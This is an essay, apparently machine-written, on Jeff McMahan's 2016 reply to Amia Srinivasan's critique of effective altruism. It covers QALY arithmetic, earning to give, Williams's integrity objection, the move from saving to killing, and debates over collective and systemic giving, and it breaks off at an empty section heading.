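# Jeff McMahan's reply to Amia Srinivasan's "Stop the Robot Apocalypse"

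## The 2015 book and Srinivasan's review of it

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good, and the movement around that project. In 2015 one of the movement's founders, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, published *Doing Good Better*, an introduction for general readers. Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher who writes on knowledge, politics and feminism, reviewed it that September in the *London Review of Books*. She criticised the movement's politics, its calculations, its ethics and its interest in AI risk. In 2016 Jeff McMahan, then White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford, answered her and other philosophical critics in an essay for *The Philosophers' Magazine*. McMahan works mainly on the ethics of killing and war.

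### The movement in 2015

Effective altruism began in two places at about the same time. In Oxford, MacAskill and his fellow graduate student Toby Ord promised to give away most of their future earnings (everything above £20,000 a year for MacAskill, above £18,000 for Ord) and started working out which charities achieved the most with the money. In 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income. Two American hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had independently set up GiveWell, which researches charities in depth and recommends a few. In 2011 MacAskill added 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity named after the hours in a working life.

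Srinivasan reported in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* that Giving What We Can had attracted more than $400 million in pledges by 2015. In *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2016) put the pledges at over $780 million from 2,014 members, who had so far donated about $16 million. GiveWell estimated that it had directed $172 million to its recommended charities since 2007. Americans alone gave almost $265 billion to charity in 2015, so effective altruism's direct share of giving was tiny. Rubenstein thought its influence on how charities measure their work, and on how some young people choose careers, mattered as well.

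The underlying moral argument dates from 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which compares two people. One walks past a drowning child because a rescue would muddy his clothes. The other buys luxuries with money that could have saved a life in a poor country. Nearly everyone condemns the man at the pond. Singer argues that distance, the only obvious difference between the two cases, has no moral weight, so whoever condemns the first man must also condemn the second. But rescuing the child muddies one set of clothes once, while the argument for giving to the global poor applies again after every donation. Singer accepted that people should therefore give at least up to the point where giving more would cause serious suffering to themselves or their dependents.

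According to Rubenstein, effective altruism added the use of evidence to pick the recipient. Singer wrote in 1972 about an emergency in East Bengal, whereas MacAskill's book advises readers against giving to high-profile disasters because the money usually does more good elsewhere.

### How the book compares ways of doing good

A donor may have to choose between a charity that treats AIDS and one that prevents blindness, and for that she needs a common unit. MacAskill uses the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts for a fraction of a QALY, and the fractions come from asking people to rate their condition. On the scale that Srinivasan cites, a year with untreated AIDS counts for 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs for 0.9, and a year of blindness for 0.4. She then works through two cases:

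- **Antiretrovirals for a 40-year-old with AIDS.** The drugs raise the quality of her next five years from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4 × 5 = 2 QALYs. They also give her five extra years at 0.9, which adds 4.5. The total is 6.5 QALYs.
- **A cure for a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70.** His quality of life rises from 0.4 to 1 for 50 years, so the gain is 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs.

By this measure the cure does more than four times as much good. Srinivasan points out that the ratings are unreliable. Dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Perhaps dialysis is less bad than outsiders imagine, or perhaps patients have forgotten what health was like. But the doubt matters little in this example, because the drugs would do more good than the cure only if a year of blindness were rated above 0.87. The patients' ages matter far more. A blind man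 of 60 with ten years to live would gain only 6 QALYs from the same cure, slightly fewer than the woman with AIDS would gain from the drugs.

The sum also leaves out cost, where the book finds its most striking differences. Rubenstein repeats one example, that $50,000 will either train and provide a guide dog for one blind American or pay for surgery that protects 500 people in a poor country from going blind through trachoma, an eye infection. She defends the method on the grounds that such gaps are often so wide that even very inexact measurements will detect them. She notes that some empirical researchers, including the economist Angus Deaton, doubt that the gaps are so large or so measurable.

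QALYs measure how much good an outcome contains. MacAskill adds two steps to decide what a particular person should do, and Srinivasan illustrates both with the choice of a career.

The first is to think about marginal value, the good done by one more unit of something rather than by the average unit. The average British doctor saves many lives, but one more would save few because Britain's many doctors already do most of the life-saving work. In a very poor country doctors are scarce, and MacAskill estimates that an extra one there does about a hundred times as much good as an extra one in Britain. Srinivasan's example is a doctor who saves the equivalent of 300 lives in a poor country over a 40-year career, or 10,950 QALYs at 36.5 per life. At that ratio, the same career in Britain would save about three.

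Marginal reasoning so far favours moving abroad. Counterfactual reasoning, which compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, then counts against it. If this doctor turned the job down, someone else would probably take it and save most of the same people. Suppose the replacement saved 250. The first doctor's own contribution would then be 50 lives and not 300. (The 250 is only an illustration; the review gives no figure.)

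Suppose she instead goes into finance and gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. At MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life saved, her $2 million would save about 580 people. Somebody else would have taken the finance job, but that person would probably not have given the money away, so she can take credit for nearly all of the 580. That is almost twice the doctor's 300 before adjusting for replacement, and the gap is much larger afterwards. Rubenstein allows that $3,400 may be optimistic, but the cost per life would have to reach about $6,700 before the financier saved only 300.

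The weak point is the assumption that someone else would otherwise do the job. MacAskill had also used it to excuse the harm that some lucrative jobs do, arguing that another banker would do the same harm. In an academic paper he compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews. Srinivasan reports that by 2015 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours had retreated from this argument, because there is good economic reason to think that a person who enters banking adds to the number of bankers. He no longer recommended the parts of banking that he thought directly harmful. The same doubt seems to apply to the doctor. If doctors are so scarce in poor countries that one more there is worth a hundred in Britain, it is not obvious that another is waiting to fill the post. Rubenstein adds that the book still called "earning to give" (taking a well-paid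 job in order to donate) a solid bet. But 80,000 Hours announced in July 2015 that only a small proportion of people should do it for the long term, so the financier illustrated the method better than the movement's current advice.

### What Srinivasan objected to

Srinivasan finds some of these results "satisfyingly counterintuitive". She first objects that the book says little about why poor people are poor, and that the word "oppression" appears in it once. She lists trade and finance, debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour among the deeper sources of misery that MacAskill does not address. She concludes that effective altruism leaves institutions as they are and studies power only "to better align itself with it".

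She also thinks that the calculations suit controlled interventions such as bed nets better than political change. MacAskill uses them to estimate the value of a student's run for Parliament, but in her view nobody can put a value and a probability on a radically reorganised society. As the figures become less certain, effective altruists have to rely more on common sense, like everyone else, and their advice becomes less distinctive.

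Srinivasan then turns to AI. A tiny chance of preventing human extinction, multiplied by an astronomical number of future lives, outweighs any help to people now living. She takes this as a sign that the method can give its users the conclusions they want, and she is not surprised that it appeals to wealthy people in Silicon Valley.

Srinivasan then raises a dilemma about how much the movement asks. If effective altruists must do the most good possible, their view is as demanding as Singer's, and MacAskill should not tell donors that they may keep a "cushy lifestyle". If they need only try to make things better, every decent person already agrees with them, and it is hard to see what is new about the movement.

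Srinivasan's "more pressing" objection is that the theory demands the wrong things. MacAskill reasons from an impartial standpoint, which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Srinivasan replies that people can only act from their own point of view, among attachments that matter morally even if they arose by accident. This is close to Bernard Williams's integrity objection, that utilitarianism cuts people off from the projects and ties that make their lives their own. She closes by connecting the ethics to the politics, arguing that a theory addressed to the lone individual, who takes everyone else's behaviour as given, can leave out the question of how things could be arranged differently.

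Srinivasan grants that nothing in the principles of effective altruism commits it to capitalism. It could turn out to favour anti-capitalist revolution, and it could count justice or self-determination among the goods it tries to increase. Someone could even earn to give for a radical cause, as Friedrich Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx. She acknowledges that some members had already taken up political advocacy, on issues from factory farming to immigration reform. Halfway through reading the book, she also set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity MacAskill endorses, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. She objects to the movement's practice and outlook, and to the moral theory she finds underneath, but she does not claim that the recommended charities fail. A defender therefore can't settle the political charge just by showing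 that effective altruism could support radical change, because Srinivasan already accepts that it could.

### First reactions

The review was online by 16 September 2015, when the philosopher Brian Leiter quoted its closing paragraph on his blog, Leiter Reports, in a post titled *More on “effective altruism”…*. He took the paragraph as a polite way of calling effective altruism "a pernicious reactionary distraction", which is much harsher than anything Srinivasan wrote. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the review in a Marginal Revolution post titled *Left-wing critique of effective altruism*. He praised the writing and singled out her paragraph of surprising findings as a good short statement of what effective altruists advise, but he disagreed with her criticism, writing only "Not my view".

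Effective altruists were fairly welcoming. A thread about the review opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 21 September, and Rubenstein later listed it among the best critical discussions of the movement. The original poster called the review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism they had seen in some time, mentioned that Srinivasan had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing, and urged members to learn from her. The poster also disputed several of her descriptions, objecting that MacAskill uses QALYs to compare outcomes, not to define the good. This is partly fair, but Srinivasan wrote "roughly", and she says later in the review that he treats health as a proxy. The poster added that MacAskill had never called the harms of finance irrelevant; he thought they were smaller than they look, and permissible for someone who gives a great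 deal away.

The most important correction concerned Srinivasan's dilemma. According to the post, effective altruism asks people to do the most good they can *with a significant share of their resources*, in practice 10 per cent or more. That would be a third option between Singer's demand and ordinary decency. But another participant in the thread shared Srinivasan's reading, and the philosopher Robert Simpson (2016), in *Moral Renegades*, also took MacAskill to be saying that people should aim for the morally best life they can lead.

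The letters that the *London Review of Books* printed in reply were about deworming and bed nets. Rajith Dissanayake and Yannis Gourtsoyannis both had letters in the issue of 8 October 2015 (*Vol. 37 No. 19*). Dissanayake questioned whether handing out bed nets works. Gourtsoyannis, a doctor, attacked the book's claim, which Srinivasan had repeated without objection, that deworming Kenyan schoolchildren improves their education more than extra textbooks or teachers would. He wrote that the claim rested almost entirely on one 2004 study, that a re-analysis had now "debunked" it, and that what children need is a decent school system. He also made a political point close to Srinivasan's own, that faith in a single pill suits a system of international health governance that leaves inequalities of wealth and power unchallenged. Leiter Reports' *More on “Effective [sic] Altruism”* (2015) reprinted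 Gourtsoyannis's letter with approval.

MacAskill answered both men on 5 November, in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2015). He cited a survey that found people used fewer than 1 per cent of nets for anything other than preventing malaria. He accepted that the deworming re-analysis had uncovered coding errors, but said these concerned untreated pupils at schools 3 to 6 kilometres away and did not directly challenge the effect on attendance. He added that the stronger case for deworming was its effect on earnings later in life.

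He was probably right that "debunked" went too far. But better attendance does not necessarily mean more learning, and according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Educational benefits of deworming children questioned by re-analysis of flagship study*, neither the original study nor the re-analysis found any benefit in exam results. MacAskill later became less happy with how the book had presented the evidence, and said so on his website's errata page. His letter did not address Srinivasan's objections about politics, the impartial standpoint or AI.

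## McMahan's 2016 essay: personal ties, common sense and tone

McMahan answered Srinivasan on ethics and politics in an eight-page essay, "Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism" (McMahan, 2016). According to Oxford University's research archive, it was published on 1 August 2016. It was the last of six pieces in a forum on effective altruism in issue 73 of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, after pieces by Peter Singer, Theron Pummer, Hilary Greaves, Rachelle Bascara, and Samantha Earle and Rupert Read.

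McMahan answers five critics together. Besides Srinivasan, they are John Gray, who had reviewed a book by Singer on effective altruism; Nakul Krishna, who had written a memoir of his graduate years at Oxford that was also a tribute to Bernard Williams; Lisa Herzog, who had argued that the movement overlooks collective reform; and Martha Nussbaum, who wrote before the movement existed. Nussbaum's *If Oxfam ran the world* (London Review of Books, 1997) reviewed a book in which the philosopher Peter Unger told affluent people to give most of what they own to groups such as Oxfam. She argued that if everyone obeyed, unelected charity officials would in effect become the government of the world. McMahan reveals that he helped write the reply that Unger signed, because Unger didn't trust himself to be temperate.

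Grouping the critics together lets McMahan show how often they repeat the same complaints, but an answer to one critic may not address another. He also argues that individuals must decide what to do given what others will actually do, and he concedes at the end that some development economists have made forceful criticisms.

An earlier draft on McMahan's website gives effective altruists one primary goal, to relieve the suffering and prevent the early deaths that poverty and disease cause. In the accepted manuscript, this is the goal only of "most of those who identify themselves as effective altruists", and McMahan adds that many of them are utilitarians whose goals may shift to whatever promises to do the most good at the time. The new wording is more accurate, but it weakens his complaint that the critics mock people whose goal they share, because a critic might share the present goal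 and reject a later one. McMahan doesn't say what a later goal might be, and he never mentions AI.

### Does effective altruism depend on utilitarianism?

McMahan thinks the critics mostly repeat Williams's objections to utilitarianism from the 1970s, as if refuting utilitarianism would refute effective altruism. He accepts that many effective altruists, perhaps most, are utilitarians. But Singer starts from one judgement that nearly everyone makes, about the drowning child, and argues that consistency then requires people to give away most of their wealth. Unger reached the same conclusion from a larger set of cases and explicitly declined to rely on any moral theory. In *Living High and Letting Die* (Unger, 1996), he argued that people judge non-givers leniently because of distracting psychological dispositions, and that their basic moral values don't support this leniency. According to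 McMahan, a critic has to find the mistake in these arguments.

Srinivasan sets out the pond argument, seems rather impressed by it, and asks how MacAskill can escape its conclusion, but she doesn't try to answer it herself. Other philosophers have tried, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* has a useful test case. Suppose you come across the drowning child on your way to make a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait. If rescuing the child were just one more way of doing good, you ought to walk on. Many people think you ought to stop. If they are right, the duty to rescue someone in front of you is separate from the general duty to help, and stronger, so the pond case supports much weaker conclusions about donations than Singer drew.

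What Singer and Unger argue for also differs from what MacAskill recommends. A case in which saving a child only muddies your clothes can't establish that people must do the most good possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, that would take a starting case in which everyone agreed that you must give up something like both your legs to save the child. The pond case also leaves open which strangers to help, and MacAskill relies on the impartial standpoint to decide. Srinivasan quotes his account of visiting a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, an injury from childbirth. He hugged the patients and they thanked him for coming. He later decided not to donate to the hospital's main charitable funder, because he could help people more elsewhere and it would be unfair to favour the women he happened to have met. Srinivasan replies that even a brief hug may create a tie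 that matters morally.

In the accepted manuscript, McMahan added a sentence saying that neither Singer's nor Unger's argument implies that everyone's well-being counts equally. This protects their arguments from Williams's criticism. It also means that MacAskill needs a further premise to get from the claim that we should give much more to the claim that we should give wherever it does the most good, regardless of whom we have met. Srinivasan was attacking that premise.

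### Williams's integrity objection

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, discusses two invented cases. George is a chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons. He can take a job developing them, and if he refuses, a keener chemist will get the job and make faster progress. Jim is a visitor in South America who can shoot one of twenty prisoners, and if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. A utilitarian thinks it is obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot.

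Williams thinks that these answers come from a doctrine of "negative responsibility". Under this doctrine, if I refuse to act, knowing that this will lead to a worse outcome than acting, I am responsible for that outcome even if it comes about through somebody else's choice. So Pedro's plans determine what Jim must do, and the rival chemist's plans determine what George must do.

Williams then asks what this does to people with commitments, who build their lives around a cause, a career, another person or even the pursuit of danger. A utilitarian will say that George's satisfaction in avoiding weapons work is already included in the calculation and is outweighed. Williams finds it absurd to ask George to set aside his deepest convictions because of that result. George sees his actions as flowing from his convictions, but the utilitarian wants him to do whatever the calculation requires. Williams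 objects to this demand, not to the distress it would cause George, and calls it an attack on integrity "in the most literal sense".

Williams left open that people may sometimes override their commitments. He thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He also set aside how to limit the "boundless obligation" to improve the world, which he called a real question but one that doesn't help with Jim, who could hardly say that the shooting was none of his business. Williams therefore separated the integrity objection from the demandingness objection, although later writers often treat them as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the related point that George surely thinks taking the job would be wrong, not just that he may turn it down.

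In one of Srinivasan's own examples, you can spend a few hours consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. A more moderate effective altruist might let you stay if you do enough good elsewhere. She thinks this misunderstands the situation, because the reason to stay is that your friend is in distress. Her other example is dealing in subprime mortgages, the risky home loans at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. She thinks you shouldn't do it even if you could achieve more good than harm with the profits, because it is your life and it matters what you do with it.

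### McMahan's argument from saving to killing

McMahan reads all of this as a claim about limits. My projects and attachments matter to me, so morality can ask only so much help of me. His reply goes roughly as follows:

1. The critics think that my being me, with my own life, can excuse me from saving a stranger.
2. The excuse has nothing to do with saving in particular. It depends only on how much my projects matter to me.
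3. Obeying the rule against killing could also damage my projects, and in some cases just as badly.
4. So the same excuse should sometimes permit me to kill her.

Suppose that a pianist can save a stranger only by giving up the career he has built his life around. In a second case, he can keep the career only by killing her. McMahan asks why the career would excuse letting her die but not killing her. Nobody wants to excuse the killing, so he concludes that something is wrong with the excuse.

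However, Srinivasan introduces her objection by saying that utilitarianism demands the wrong things, rather than too much. She thinks you *should* stay with your friend, not merely that you should be excused for it. In her mortgage example, it is wrong to harm people for profit even when the profit would do more good than the harm, and anyone who accepts that can forbid the pianist's killing without difficulty. McMahan quotes the mortgage sentence but omits its final clause, in which Srinivasan contrasts what you do with your life with "what is done because of it". There she distinguishes acting from letting things happen, which would block McMahan's step from saving to killing.

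When someone posted McMahan's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter made much the same objection. The commenter thought that giving to effective charities was probably obligatory but rejected impartiality. On this view, the critics are defending a partial morality, which McMahan has mistaken for a request for exemptions from an impartial one. A partial morality can include reasons not to kill strangers and reasons to give to them.

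McMahan's argument works better against Gray, who complained that many people would hardly find life worth living if their projects had value only as means to the general good. Gray's complaint is much closer to a claim about limits.

It also has a well-known precursor. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) proposed that each person may weigh their own interests up to M times as heavily as anyone else's. They may then choose an act that is worse overall if the loss to others is at most M times their own gain. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), pointed out that this rule depends on the size of the loss and not on who causes it. Most people think they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If M is large enough to permit keeping the money, it is also large enough to permit killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

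In a later essay, added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler replied that giving up the two sums is not an equal sacrifice. The murderer gets his $10,000 along with fear, shame and the risk of prison, so he loses little by going without it. More generally, preventing starvation abroad demands a great deal of people, whereas not posting poisoned food parcels demands almost nothing. This reply works less well for somebody who could kill without a qualm, so Scheffler added that a general practice of killing for gain would be catastrophic in a way that a general failure to give is not. He also suggested a different permission, under which people may favour themselves as long as they don't harm others in doing so. Rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than rules requiring help, and they fit the way people ordinarily think about responsibility. But he allowed that some readers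 would not be persuaded and would still regard the reason for drawing the line at harm as an open question.

McMahan avoids the point about costs by supposing that the killing matters as much to the agent as avoiding the rescue does. Kagan himself accepted that a separate ban on harming would solve the problem. Scheffler had rejected such bans, but Srinivasan's mortgage example suggests that she accepts one.

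Even without an absolute ban, step 4 follows only if the reason to save someone is as strong as the reason not to kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose that intentionally killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and that I may count my own life as heavily as ten. Then I needn't die to save two strangers, because my life counts as ten. But I may not kill an innocent person to save myself, because ten is still less than 100.

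A defender of McMahan can still ask why the reason not to kill should be so much stronger. Williams offers little help. He thought that the distinction between action and inaction breaks down in hard cases, and he preferred to distinguish a person's own projects from other people's. But a killing can serve the killer's own project, so that distinction doesn't explain why the reason against it should be stronger.

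One promising answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry credits to Fiona Woollard, starts from ownership. If I were morally required to give up my body, time and money whenever somebody else would benefit slightly more, they wouldn't really be mine. The same idea seems to rule out killing, because the stranger's body belongs to her and I can't claim it for my career. McMahan mentions only in brackets that the stranger too has her own life, but on this account that fact separates the two cases. The answer doesn't settle how much I may keep. Srinivasan might also hesitate to use it, since her politics give her reason to doubt that the rich are entitled to all they have.

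Ordinary judgements about killing are also less simple than McMahan assumes. Many people think you may vaporise an innocent man who is falling off a cliff and will otherwise crush you, but many of them deny that you may throw a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save yourself. So saving your own life sometimes seems to excuse killing an innocent person, and philosophers disagree about when and why.

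### Ridicule and bad faith

McMahan opens by calling philosophers' commentaries on effective altruism contemptuous and weakly argued. He says Srinivasan assumes that merely reporting MacAskill's views will make them look ridiculous, and he cites her phrase "satisfyingly counterintuitive" as evidence. He seems to misread her. Srinivasan uses the phrase to introduce a list of findings, gives a reason for most of them and disputes none. One is that giving up eggs does more for animals than giving up beef, because caged hens live worse lives and the average American consumes 0.8 of a laying hen a year but only 0.1 of a beef cow. Another is that British hothouse tomatoes can have five times the carbon footprint of Spanish ones. Cowen, in his Marginal Revolution post, also read the passage as a straight summary.

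McMahan could have chosen better examples of Srinivasan making fun of the movement. She calls MacAskill's prose "patter" and describes the book as a "feel-good guide". She also reports that the careers quiz on the 80,000 Hours website recommended consultancy, then politics when she changed her answers to say that she was bad at maths. But she is gentler than the other reviewers McMahan groups her with. He complains that three of the reviewers end by accusing a philosopher of debasing philosophy. Nussbaum did write that Unger had "sold it out", but Srinivasan writes only that nobody would blame you for hoping that philosophy has more to give.

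McMahan's charge of bad faith is harder to defend. He promises early on not to speculate about the critics' psychology, but later says that their mockery is "suggestive of bad faith". A person can mock a view and sincerely think it false, and the critics' objections need an answer either way. He also accuses unnamed critics of moral exhibitionism when they mention in parentheses how much they have given to charity. He may mean Srinivasan's remark about GiveDirectly, but she gives no figure, and she mentions the donation to concede that MacAskill's cheerful approach may work. The forum commenter agreed with McMahan about the critics' tone and admitted to having used it, but complained that effective altruists can be just as irritating when they treat their philosophy as obvious and assume that anyone who disagrees can't be trying very hard to help.

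### Whether common sense can settle the matter

McMahan is more convincing when he says that Gray and Srinivasan treat ordinary moral beliefs as immune to argument. Gray observes that for most people, living ethically isn't about doing the most good. McMahan replies that this is true but largely irrelevant to whether morality requires people to do the most good.

McMahan cites against Srinivasan her remark that impersonal decision-making is not our everyday sense of the ethical life. In the review, she goes on to question MacAskill's approach, which would force people to rethink kindness, dignity and responsibility until these ideas could survive the impartial standpoint. She asks, "why think this is the right way round?" and suggests that perhaps the impartial standpoint can't survive *our* scrutiny. Her view allows that ordinary beliefs could be wrong, but she asks why they should be judged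 from the impartial standpoint. This is a fair question, though she offers her own answer only as a "perhaps" and doesn't argue for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a permission to favour one's own friends and projects needs a deeper justification. Kagan thought it did. He examined three attempts to justify it, found them all inadequate, and suggested that the intuition might be mistaken. Others would welcome a justification but think people may rely on the permission without one. On Kagan's view, the critics of effective altruism still need to give that justification, whereas on the other view MacAskill has to explain why people should give up something they have good reason to believe.

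McMahan sides with Kagan, partly because he finds the common view shallow whenever he considers a moral issue carefully. He thinks common beliefs are often confused and inconsistent, and he agrees with Derek Parfit that people have only recently begun to study morality without deferring to ancient religious texts. He also notes that most people once accepted slavery and ridiculed the early abolitionists, the campaigners for women's suffrage, and the opponents of vivisection. He suggests that future generations may see affluent people who let the poor die much as people now see slave drivers.

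These examples show that a moral view can be right even when almost everyone finds it absurd, but people have also ridiculed reformers who were wrong, so the examples don't show that effective altruists are right. McMahan can't distrust all common beliefs, because Singer's argument rests on one, that we should save the drowning child. He can say that when two common beliefs conflict, we must give up at least one. But then he needs a reason to keep the belief about the child and give up the belief that people may spend their money on themselves, which is why Unger's account of distracting dispositions matters so much.

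The comparison with slave drivers also assumes part of what is in dispute, since a slave driver harms people, while an affluent person who doesn't donate fails to help them. Critics who think this difference is important can reject the comparison and still condemn slavery as strongly as McMahan does.

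## The dispute over political change and calculation, 2016 to 2026

A reader who agrees with MacAskill on every question about friendship and integrity can still doubt that bed nets are the right answer to world poverty. Srinivasan raises two political objections. She argues that effective altruists' sums "presuppose that everyone else will continue to conduct business as usual", and that these sums can't be used to weigh radical change.

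Srinivasan's example is an Oxford student of politics, philosophy and economics who asked MacAskill whether to go into electoral politics. He worked out that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs. He then conservatively estimated the resources an average MP controls and put the expected value of her running for Parliament at £8 million, which was high enough, compared with her other options, to justify the move. Srinivasan then asks what the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be, when success might even change what sort of people there are.

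The two careers show how Srinivasan's objections are connected. MacAskill could estimate the value of the student's career because the British state already exists and a successful student would direct part of its budget. A revolutionary wants to replace the institutions on which such estimates depend. The method can therefore value careers within present institutions but not careers spent overturning them, whatever the user's politics. This doesn't show that revolution is worth more, because someone who can't estimate its benefits can't estimate its harms either. Her only alternative is that people do what strikes them as best.

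The difficulty also applies to political change well short of revolution. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Iason Gabriel says that effective altruists prefer randomised controlled trials, which compare people or villages that get a programme with similar ones that don't. Trials work well for pills and cash grants, but nobody can run one on a nationwide campaign. When Gabriel wrote, all but one of the top charities of GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, which many trials have studied. He suspects that effective altruists have overlooked campaigning as a result.

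### McMahan's doctor

McMahan accepts the description in the first objection but denies that it is a fault. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* he calls it "exactly right" that each person should choose her own actions by looking at how other people will actually behave. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, so he can determine only his own actions. He thinks his chance of making a difference to badly off people may be substantially lower if he tries to reform his government or the global economy than if he gives direct aid. Since it is better if both things happen, he wants a division of moral labour, with some people helping the poorest directly while others work for institutional change. He says that condemning the direct helpers as self-indulgent is like condemning a doctor who treats the victims of a war for not eliminating its root causes. He also worries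 that people who come to see poverty as a problem for states and classes will happily leave it to them.

The analogy refutes the view that only root causes deserve effort. Christopher Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, adds that anyone who held this view would have to oppose freeing a wrongly convicted prisoner, since his release does nothing about the causes of wrongful convictions. But he also writes that, as far as he can tell, nobody holds it. Srinivasan certainly doesn't, since she gives to GiveDirectly. She objects to a book and a movement that offer thousands of people guidance on improving the world but little explanation of why it is unjust. A closer analogy would be a medical college that trained every student it could to treat the wounded and seldom considered whether some of them should negotiate a ceasefire instead. Its graduates would do nothing wrong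 by treating patients, but the college might still be training too many doctors and too few negotiators. A division of labour requires some view of how many people should do each job, and McMahan doesn't offer one.

McMahan's remark about probability is also incomplete, because he compares only the chances of success, while effective altruists multiply the chance of success by the size of the benefit. A campaign with one chance in a thousand of helping 100,000 people helps 100 in expectation, which makes it ten times as good as a donation that is certain to help ten. To compare the benefits, McMahan would need the kind of calculation that Srinivasan thinks nobody can do. He never answers her on that point, and his essay doesn't mention the student or the revolutionary.

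He does quote the reply to Nussbaum that he wrote with Unger, which assumes that "for the foreseeable future there would be no radical institutional changes". This assumption is safe for one reader deciding what to do with her money, but less safe for a movement, which can change what other people do.

### Giving separately and giving together

Brian Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, defended the movement at greater length by posing a dilemma for its critics. If a person's efforts would help to bring about a good reform, this may well be the best thing she can do, because reforms affect so many people, and she should then already do it under effective altruism's own principle. If her efforts would achieve nothing because too few others will join, it is unreasonable to ask her to neglect people she could help. Either way, the critic has found no fault in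 the principle. Berkey even allows that all effective altruists should perhaps spend most of their time and money on institutional reform, if the evidence supports doing so.

Berkey also notes that global reform takes a long time, so it would help different people from those whom a donation helps now. Respect for today's poor therefore can't require putting reform first. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he found it puzzling that someone would vote for much higher taxes but not give the same money away voluntarily. The critic can answer that a tax collects from everyone and so achieves far more for the same personal sacrifice. Berkey (2024) later argued in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations* that donating is itself an appropriate response to injustice, and often one of the best ways for people who benefit from injustice to meet their obligations.

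The dilemma works against critics who reject the principle of doing the most good. But Srinivasan had already granted that the principle might favour revolution. She doubts whether anybody can work out which half of the dilemma applies.

Alexander Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, found a problem that remains even when everyone follows the principle correctly. Two donors each choose between GiveDirectly and a group that lobbies against restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors fund the lobbyists, the restrictions go and millions escape poverty. If only one does, the lobbyists fail and her money is wasted. Antonin Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, scores games of this kind as follows, with 0 for the worst result:

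| | You fund GiveDirectly | You fund the lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| **I fund GiveDirectly** | 1 | 0 |
| **I fund the lobbyists** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose you fund GiveDirectly. I then get 1 if I do the same and 0 if I fund the lobbyists, so I fund GiveDirectly. You reason the same way about me. Each of us has done the most good possible given the other's choice, but together we have missed the better outcome. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete, though not mistaken, because it leaves out what a group ought to do together. He suggests that donors could reason as a team, each doing her part in the best joint plan as long as she expects the others to do theirs.

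This is a stronger version of the complaint about individualism than Srinivasan's own. McMahan's reply that he is not a community doesn't answer it, because a donor may still belong to a community that can plan. However, Broi doubts that team reasoning adds anything. If I know that you will fund the lobbyists, I can conclude through individual reasoning that I should join you. If I don't know, team reasoning gives me no assurance that you will. Real donors can also talk to each other, and an individual who wants to do the most good has good reason to start the conversation.

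Freiman suggests that a dominant assurance contract would help. Each donor pledges $5,000 to the campaign, and the organiser collects the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If they fall short, donors get their money back with a $200 bonus, and can give $5,200 to GiveDirectly. Pledging is then the better choice whether or not others join. Somebody has to fund the bonuses, which would cost almost $400,000 if the campaign fell one donor short. It is harder to know whether $10 million would be enough. Dietz wonders whether the $25 million that members of Giving What We Can had donated by then would have done more good if spent against Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016. But he points out that Hillary Clinton lost after outspending Trump by about $370 million.

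Broi thinks critics should look at the movement's working assumptions instead of its principles. Effective altruists usually look for neglected problems because they assume diminishing returns: the more money a problem has already attracted, the less the next pound will achieve. But a law either passes or doesn't, so money spent on passing one may achieve nothing until there is enough of it, and then achieve a great deal. Broi adapts an image from a talk by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who compared choosing a cause to prospecting for gold. Prospectors who always pick up the loose nuggets first may never assemble the crew to dig out a large seam. Likewise, donors who always fund the best small opportunity have little reason to save up or pool their money. Côté and Steuwer raise a related objection, that charity assessments wrongly assume that benefits vary continuously with the scale of a programme.

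Broi doesn't claim that there is a reform worth saving up for. He also sees that returns might still diminish when nobody knows how much money a reform needs, because each extra pound then raises the chance of success, perhaps by less and less. His argument gives effective altruists a reason to check whether returns diminish for each campaign.

### One more person building a fence

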